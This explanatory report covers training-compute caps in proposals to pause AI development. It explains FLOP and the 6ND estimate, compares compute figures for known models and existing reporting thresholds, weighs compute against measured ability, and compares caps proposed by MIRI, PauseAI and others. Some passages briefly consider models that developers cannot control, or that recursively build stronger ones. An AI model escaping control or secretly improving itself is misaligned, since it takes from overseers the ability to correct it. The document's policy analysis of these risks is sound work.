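# Training-compute caps in proposals to pause AI development

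## Training compute and how it is measured

A training-compute cap limits how much arithmetic anyone may use to train one AI model. It is the central rule in many proposals to pause AI development, and is meant to keep developers from building more capable systems until researchers know how to control them. The cap is set as a number of calculations, which a law can specify in advance and an inspector can check. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. How strict this limit is depends on what counts as an operation and how many operations it took to train the models people already use.

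### FLOP and FLOP/s

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Nearly all the computation in training a language model is multiplication of large grids of numbers, so total FLOP is a fair measure of the size of a training run, regardless of which chips were used.

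FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a speed. It describes a chip or a cluster of chips, and it relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. The two are easy to mix up, partly because many writers put "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. A cap limits the total, and a small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough. To get from one to the other:

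training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips deliver in practice. They lose the rest waiting for data or for each other. A calculation in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* on the forum LessWrong starts from 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole cluster. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

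The chip speed in that calculation is for 8-bit numbers. With more precise 16-bit numbers, an H100 runs at about half that speed, or 989 trillion operations per second. Since developers use many kinds of chip, analysts often convert them all into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the speed of one H100. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. These equal 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip, according to *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI models and hardware.

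The choice of precision can change an estimate considerably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work, calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure is correct if the chips run without a break at their full 16-bit speed, which nobody achieves, or if they run at half their 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume when estimating training costs. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would need five years.

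### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with input text to predict what comes next. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, it predicts the next one, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable.

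Post-training is any later training of that model. Developers may fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

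Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. Each token takes less compute than it did in training, but a popular model produces an enormous number of them. Reinforcement learning also includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. This makes detailed rules for counting training compute harder to write.

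"Training compute" means the FLOP used to set a model's parameters, in both pre-training and post-training. Many published estimates cover only pre-training, because outsiders can calculate its compute from two numbers.

### The 6ND estimate

The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that are active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting steps. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter per token. It then has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another four. The formula ignores some smaller costs, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another,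 but in ordinary pre-training these hardly matter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the easy case. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts": the network contains many parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

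6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high. It would also rank DeepSeek-V3 above Llama, even though DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute. DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to the same base model to make DeepSeek-R1, whose total training compute Scher and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁴. In this case, post-training added only modestly to the total.

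### Estimates for models whose makers publish little

The formula needs N and D, which the leading labs mostly don't disclose. They regard training compute as a competitive secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Outsiders therefore have to estimate compute by other methods. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 from the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by the rental price of chips.

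When even that information is missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It uses models of known compute to fit a curve for how each benchmark score rises with compute, then finds the compute that matches the model's score. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% interval for the error ran up to a factor of 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method fails for OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models whose scores depend partly on long computation at inference, so Epoch AI gives no number for them and judges only that they probably exceed 10²⁵.

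Two equal compute figures can differ greatly in reliability. Epoch AI lists both Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Llama figure is based on Meta's published parameter and token counts, while Epoch AI marks the GPT-4o figure as low-precision.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²² | LLaMA 7B (2023) | 6ND, from Meta's published figures |
| 3 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020) | 6ND, from OpenAI's published figures |
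| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 6ND, from DeepSeek's published figures |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B (2025) | Scher and colleagues |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) | Epoch AI, low precision |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Epoch AI, high precision |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4.5 (2025) | Epoch AI, low precision |
| 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3 (2025) | Epoch AI, high precision |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) | Epoch AI |

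Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that a training run of 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. MIRI later estimated that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars.

Figures for the largest training runs are less certain. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run. Several figures for 2026 are higher. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times count of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The LessWrong calculation above is an outsider's guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

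On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less. His statement is reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The count includes post-training, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that because McCandlish said "most", the biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

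The two sets of figures seem compatible. The largest training run of 2026 probably used about 10²⁷ FLOP, though the evidence is second-hand and the estimate could be several times too high or too low. Some models at or near the frontier used a tenth of that or less.

### What more compute buys

Developers spend on this scale because of scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls predictably as the model, the data and the compute grow. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the relation as a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Its simplest form is L = k/Cᵃ, where L is loss, C is compute, and k and a are constants. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about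 11%.

The scaling law does not predict what an 11% lower loss lets a model do. MIRI calls the loss figure "meaningless" until someone ties it to real-world abilities, and adds that scaling laws hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, while both keep improving. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss after pre-training, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a combined index of ability as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 机器之心. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* More compute still tends to make a better model, other things equal, but developers find out how much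 better only after training it.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

Several governments have already written amounts of training compute into law as reporting thresholds. Under these laws, a developer can still train a model of any size but takes on duties once the training run passes a certain amount of compute. A cap would make a training run above the limit illegal.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds. A general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. By about then, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models that it believed were above the threshold.

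California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, and developers above it have to publish their safety practices and report critical incidents. SB 53 is in force, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), discusses the choices California still has to make in implementing it.

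The same number appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. It also set a separate threshold for hardware, requiring owners to report any cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, and a cluster of that size running at its peak would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than twelve days.

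The cap that Scher and colleagues propose is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's 10²⁶. But 10²⁶ has begun to look high even for reporting requirements, which are much milder than a cap. A Claude model trained with less compute than that is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however well it performs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation on AI safety. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30. He said that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, and that the threshold would raise costs for smaller developers and so benefit richer labs. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect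 Anthropic more than most of its competitors, IT之家 reports, because he believes the company gets more out of each FLOP than they do.

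## Why pause advocates limit compute and not ability

The first widely signed call for a pause set its limit by ability. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute on March 22, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly.

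The letter doesn't define "more powerful", so it is hard to verify that nobody is training a more powerful system. Which of two models is more powerful can depend on the measure, as with GPT-4.5 and o3. People raised this problem at once. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It didn't propose a number. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's training compute, so other labs could only have guessed how much compute a threshold set at GPT-4's level would allow.

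Even a carefully worded ban on ability would be hard to obey and enforce. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so they might break the ban by accident. Inspectors could prove a violation only by testing a model that the ban was supposed to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason for limiting compute instead. MIRI would prefer to limit ability directly, but expects that a model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone has measured its ability.

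Tests of a finished model can also miss dangers. The proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), co-written by Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers have a long record of accidents and know how aircraft fail. AI evaluators can test only for dangers that someone has thought of.

### The case for compute

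*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest account of why compute is useful to regulators. Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before training starts, and the 6ND formula uses these to estimate the training compute in FLOP. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers already have a financial reason to estimate this accurately. A regulator can therefore approve or forbid a run before it begins, and a developer is unlikely to exceed the limit by mistake.

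Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million and a run of 10²⁵ about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Rules at that level affect a few rich companies but not universities or small firms. This advantage shrinks as the limit is lowered. A great many organisations can afford the roughly $1 million that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs, and the compute a dollar buys on AI chips has been doubling roughly every two years. The cap Scher and colleagues propose would therefore affect far more people than the reporting thresholds Heim and Koessler were defending.

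Outsiders can check compute because large training runs need a lot of conspicuous hardware. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an early version of the agreement, Scher (2025) says that one H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Scher also estimates, with some uncertainty, that about three factories in the world make the processors for all advanced AI chips. Governments can watch those factories and withhold the chips from anyone who breaks the rules. They can't control data or algorithms in the same way, because anyone can copy them. A cloud company can also count the hours that a customer's chips have run without looking at the customer's model or data, which should make inspection easier to accept.

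Much of this checking is still only planned. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures reported by developers. The tools that a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. Existing methods should be good enough to find a very large data centre. They are much less reliable for small ones, as Scher concedes, and small ones matter if the cap is low. MIRI says that 100,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips doing a run of 10²⁴.

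The remaining argument is that compute roughly tracks ability. With a given method and given data, using less compute produces a less capable model, so staying under the cap limits ability. By contrast, Heim and Koessler note that a developer might be able to escape a rule based on a particular benchmark by lowering a model's score on it without making the model much less capable.

### Why the limit falls on training

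These arguments would justify using compute to decide who has to file a report. To justify a ban, advocates add the premise that once a dangerous model exists, nobody can reliably get rid of it.

Barnett (2026) sets out the argument in *The Closing Window*. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs such as the H100, but the finished model can run on just a few. The parameters (weights) of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold and run such a model. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, monitoring would begin at clusters of about that size, so people could run the model on hardware that no inspector visits.

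A company that deleted every copy of a dangerous model would have no way to prove this to a rival government, because developers keep many copies of the weights on different chips during ordinary training and regularly save intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and points out that a developer could extract a secret copy much more easily than an outside thief could. Once such a model exists, governments therefore have to monitor everyone who might be running it, including owners of small clusters, whereas preventing its training only requires monitoring the clusters large enough to produce it.

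Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm itself or substantially help someone build another model that could. The main example is a model that automates AI research. Its owner could use it to discover better training methods through inference alone, and those methods might allow a smaller training run to produce a more dangerous model.

Today's models take less hardware to run than to train, which is why people can download open models and run them on their own machines. That gap could narrow if a model became dangerous only after very long computation on each task, because its users might then need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. In August 2025, Scher said that governments could ban large training runs and leave inference alone because, as far as he knew, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. If someone has done so by the time a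 cap takes effect, the cap will not be enough.

The case for a rule that applies before training depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. If the worry is that strangers will use a model to design a weapon, the developer can train the model, test it and, if the results are bad, keep it on secure servers. The model could still be stolen, but the developer has a chance to act between training and harm. That chance may never come if the developer can't control the model or secretly uses it to build a stronger one. Most pause advocates are worried about these last two dangers, so they want the rule to apply before training.

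### How well compute predicts risk

The best-known case against compute thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker's July 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments chose the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds without scientific justification. She points to many small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B despite having less than a twentieth as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the average score of the best small models roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%.

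These comparisons are of parameter counts, but a cap would limit FLOP. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴. The better model therefore had about a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, so the comparison still supports Hooker's point, but less strongly.

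She attributes the gains to better data, better model designs and techniques applied after pre-training, many of which add little or nothing to training compute. Training compute also doesn't measure safety work, so a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of FLOP as equally risky even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Her clearest example of a badly chosen threshold is from Executive Order 14110, which set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much, but she judges that it didn't pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

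The best later evidence supports both sides. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was due to training compute, general progress in methods, the developer's own techniques and peculiarities of the individual model. Compute explained about a third of the variation across all the models, but they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it.

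The frontier figure is probably too high. It comes from comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, based on a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute between them. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies around 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, more than sixty times Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, compute accounts for only about half as much of the improvement as the frontier figure suggests, though that would still be a large contribution.

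The spread in efficiency is the more worrying result for someone choosing a cap. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the major developers, adjusting for the company and the release period, and found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Some of these models are specialised, which widens the gap. Even so, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a very good recipe might match a run of 4 × 10²⁵ with a poor one. The first would just fit under the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and the second would be well over the European reporting threshold.

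Events in 2026 have also supported Hooker's argument. The Claude models that advanced the frontier that year were trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They are exceptions to the pattern that Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* cited in defense of thresholds, that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", mainly because developers can now improve results by using more compute for inference and by giving models tools. It seems right that training compute alone doesn't determine capability, but Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that it still matters a great deal.

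Hooker's claim that nobody can predict abilities from scale has held up less well, at least for ordinary benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to the benchmark scores of smaller training runs and used them to predict the scores of larger ones. A simple power law was the most reliable, and its average error stayed below 10%, the paper's threshold for success, across a wide range of cutoffs between small and large runs. All of those cutoffs were far below 10²⁴ FLOP, though. Predicting a score on an existing test is also much easier than predicting how many FLOP it takes to produce a model that can do AI research by itself. MIRI agrees with Hooker that nobody knows how many FLOP that would take.

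### A first filter or a ban

Heim and Koessler criticise Hooker's essay for lacking nuance, but they accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. The last is especially weak because risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

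They conclude that the cruder the measure, the milder the duties attached to it should be. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and have regulators base any requirements on the results of tests and risk assessments. European law takes this approach to large online platforms, where one with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates but can keep operating.

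Other writers on AI regulation mostly agree. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute as an initial metric for finding models that need more oversight. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling": a large training run can put a system in a stricter category, but a small one can't exempt a system that tests show is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) comes closest to rejecting a cap outright, since a cap uses compute to decide whether training may go ahead. It states that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may proceed.

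Mistakes are harder to discover under a cap than under a filter. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests and then releases it. A cap would prevent the model from being trained, so nobody would learn that it was harmless. Heim and Koessler allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can drop them when they turn out to be unnecessary, but under a cap regulators would never see the test results that could best show this. Hooker's alternative doesn't transfer to a pause either. She would have regulators examine the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on several measures of risk. That works for choosing which models to audit, but some models will always rank in the top 5–10%, so a ban based on the ranking would forbid them however safe they were, and the threshold would rise as models improved.

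Pause advocates accept that compute is a crude measure. MIRI cites Hooker's essay and lists much the same weaknesses. Al Ramiah and colleagues call compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" proxy, and would use tests of ability to adjust the cap over time, not to trigger the pause. Advocates argue that a crude rule that takes effect early is better than a precise one that takes effect too late. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff an unknown distance away. The driver should brake now, because they could measure the distance precisely only at the edge.

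This is a good answer to the complaint that a cap would forbid harmless models, if one accepts that a trained model can't be recalled and that the danger is grave. MIRI acknowledges that too low a cap would leave "a huge amount of value on the table", and its agreement would let people keep using existing models to reduce that loss.

A compute cap does not stop someone from training a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows. To reduce that risk, pause advocates would set the cap well below the current frontier and restrict research into better methods. MIRI says that compute tracks ability reasonably well "especially when algorithmic progress is restricted". The evidence on predicting ability from compute fits this, since scores follow compute closely among models trained with the same methods and data, and much less closely when those differ. The case for the cap is therefore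 considerably stronger if the research restrictions work, but Scher considers verifying them one of the plan's weak points. Even if they do work, the cap might be too high. MIRI describes its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as a gamble that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement starts.

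## The caps that have been proposed and how the numbers were chosen

Published proposals put the cap anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, with MIRI's limit at the bottom of that range. A run at the top would use roughly a thousand times as much compute as one at MIRI's limit, about as much as the largest run of 2026. People who largely agree about the danger have proposed caps at both ends, and Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, helped write proposals at each.

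Miotti (2023a), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty under which states would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. He gave reasons for the number in *Taking control* (2023b), a policy paper for the AI Safety Summit that the British government held that autumn. A year later, PauseAI (2024) called for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the same week, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced *A Narrow Path*, a much longer plan with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute published, has the same cap. The other two proposals from 2025 are by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues at MIRI.

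Many other plans for international agreements don't include a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans and finds thresholds in only four. The other four leave the limit open because they focus on how to verify an agreement. The table's figures for *A Narrow Path* come from this comparison.

| Proposal | Date | Ban above (FLOP) | Lower thresholds | Exceptions |
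|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | November 2023 | 10²⁴ | Regulation from 10²¹ | One international consortium, in *Taking control*, but not in the treaty |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | October 2024 | 10²⁷ | Licence from 10²⁵ | — |
| PauseAI | October 2024 | 10²⁵, or 10¹² parameters, or ability expected to exceed GPT-4 | Approval above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters | Systems with guaranteed safety; narrow AI |
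| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10²⁷ | Reporting from 10²⁵ | None until countries agree to lift the cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | June 2025 | 10²⁵ | — | — |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10²² | Models that already exist; possible carve-outs for safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine |

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not clearly propose 10²⁵ as a strict cap. They mention it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and describe it as an initial ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict cap, which is probably what the group had in mind, since Koopmanschap is an author of both papers. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing requirement, but Aguirre's own text asks developers only to report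 runs above 10²⁵.

These numbers have changed little since they were proposed. In May 2026, PauseAI's website still showed the October 2024 version, and Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 list repeats the 2025 figures unchanged. The largest training runs have grown about twenty-five-fold since late 2024, so a cap that was once far above them may now be level with them.

### Freezing the frontier or going below it

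The caps differ even more when compared with the models of their time. When Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, their cap was about twenty-five times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of that year, so nobody would have had to stop anything. MIRI's cap was about a five-hundredth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest known model at the time, and would have ended frontier training.

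The caps differ mainly because their advocates want to prevent different things. Aguirre's cap is meant to stop superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, and above all a runaway process in which AI systems build better ones. Keep the Future Human treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across most tasks, as a separate problem. Aguirre writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a socially disruptive AGI unless the limit is quite low, and relies mainly on liability law instead. Developers of systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm whether or not they were at fault.

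Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose extensive regulation of systems below the cap. A developer would need a national authority to approve its safety plan before training, and would later have to guarantee that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. Executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. One way to avoid strict liability would be to stay below a compute threshold set at least ten times lower than the cap, at 10²⁶ FLOP or less. Aguirre calls the cap a "hard backstop" in case the other rules fail.

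*A Narrow Path* is also stricter than its cap suggests. According to its summary, it aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, and to use that time to build stable international institutions and a science of controllable AI. Aguirre says the plan would send all frontier development through a single international body. He endorses it but expects it to need even more political will than his own essay's proposal. Comparing only the highest number in each plan would therefore exaggerate how much these proposals differ from MIRI's.

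Aguirre explains in a footnote to Keep the Future Human that he chose 10²⁷ because it was more compute than had been used to train any AI system by then. He adds that a different number might be justified once people understand better how ability grows with compute. Grok-3, from early 2025, had used a little under half as much, so the cap left developers room for about one more doubling. They had probably used up that room by late 2026, and the same cap would now roughly freeze the size of the largest training runs.

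A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would not stop models from becoming more capable. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than a tenth of that compute to train, and their developer could have kept improving them for some time without coming near the cap. Better methods will produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, so anyone who wants to prevent models from surpassing today's best has to set the cap below that model's compute, by enough to offset the improvements they expect, or stop the improvements as well.

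The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) distinguishes two goals for a cap. Someone worried about job losses may want no model ever to be more capable than those that exist when the agreement starts, since even a slightly better model could put more people out of work. MIRI's own goal is to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous model. It hopes that the dangerous level is somewhere above the current frontier, and if it knew how far above, it could recommend a higher cap. Since it doesn't know, it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution. The two goals lead to similar caps now, but evidence that the danger was far away would give MIRI a reason to raise its cap and would not reassure someone worried about jobs.

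Caps set below the frontier also differ in whether they apply to existing models. Miotti's treaty would have states prohibit the development of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and their "deployment, transfer, possession and use". GPT-4, released eight months before the proposal, had taken about twenty times that much compute, so countries that signed would have had to withdraw it. MIRI chose the same number but would let people keep using every model that existed before the agreement, including those above the cap. People who use AI would therefore give up much less under MIRI's proposal than under Miotti's.

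### Where the earlier numbers came from

Miotti recommended 10²⁴ because it was "around the size of ChatGPT". The cap is about three times the training compute of GPT-3 and a twentieth of GPT-4's. Miotti adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less, so it would affect only the few companies trying to build ever larger general systems.

The rest of the argument is that human-level AI might be close. Miotti cites a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines to match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 had scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and Dario Amodei thought human-level AI could arrive within two or three years. Better algorithms were also making models more powerful with the same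 compute.

These are reasons to act soon and to set the cap low, but they don't explain why it should be 10²⁴ specifically. Moravec's forecast was about computer speed, measured in operations per second, so converting it into a total for a training run requires choosing how long the run lasts. The exam results came from a model well above the cap, and they would support 5 × 10²⁴ or 3 × 10²³ about equally well. At one point the paper also warns that AGI could emerge if the cap is "too low" and that safe development would suffer if it is "too high", but Miotti evidently meant the reverse.

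The lower threshold in Miotti's treaty would affect many more people than the cap. Anyone developing or using a system above 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as outside audits, security requirements and risk assessments. One H100 doing ordinary 16-bit training at 40% utilisation passes 10²¹ operations in about a month, at a cost of around $1,000. LLaMA 7B, a small model by the standards of 2023, took forty times as much. The promise in *Taking control* to leave most of the field unhindered is hard to square with a threshold that a graduate student could cross. (The treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so it isn't even clear how to count a 16-bit run.)

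*Taking control* would exempt only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) from the cap. MAGIC would work in a closed, high-security facility on controlling advanced AI. The exemption would remove the commercial race and leave governments a single project to watch. But nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and an international laboratory would face that problem as much as a company would. Miotti would let MAGIC go ahead only with compelling evidence that it could do so safely. The treaty has no exemption, but the agency it would set up could lift the ban if there were similar evidence.

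Like the 2023 open letter, PauseAI wanted to stop at GPT-4, but it also defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which the letter did not. A model counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests: more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities that its developers would expect to exceed GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice PauseAI's cap, so a company that repeated OpenAI's training run exactly would be making a model "more powerful than GPT-4". The estimate is imprecise, and the gap may only be the result of rounding to the nearest power of ten, but a factor of two is a large difference in training compute.

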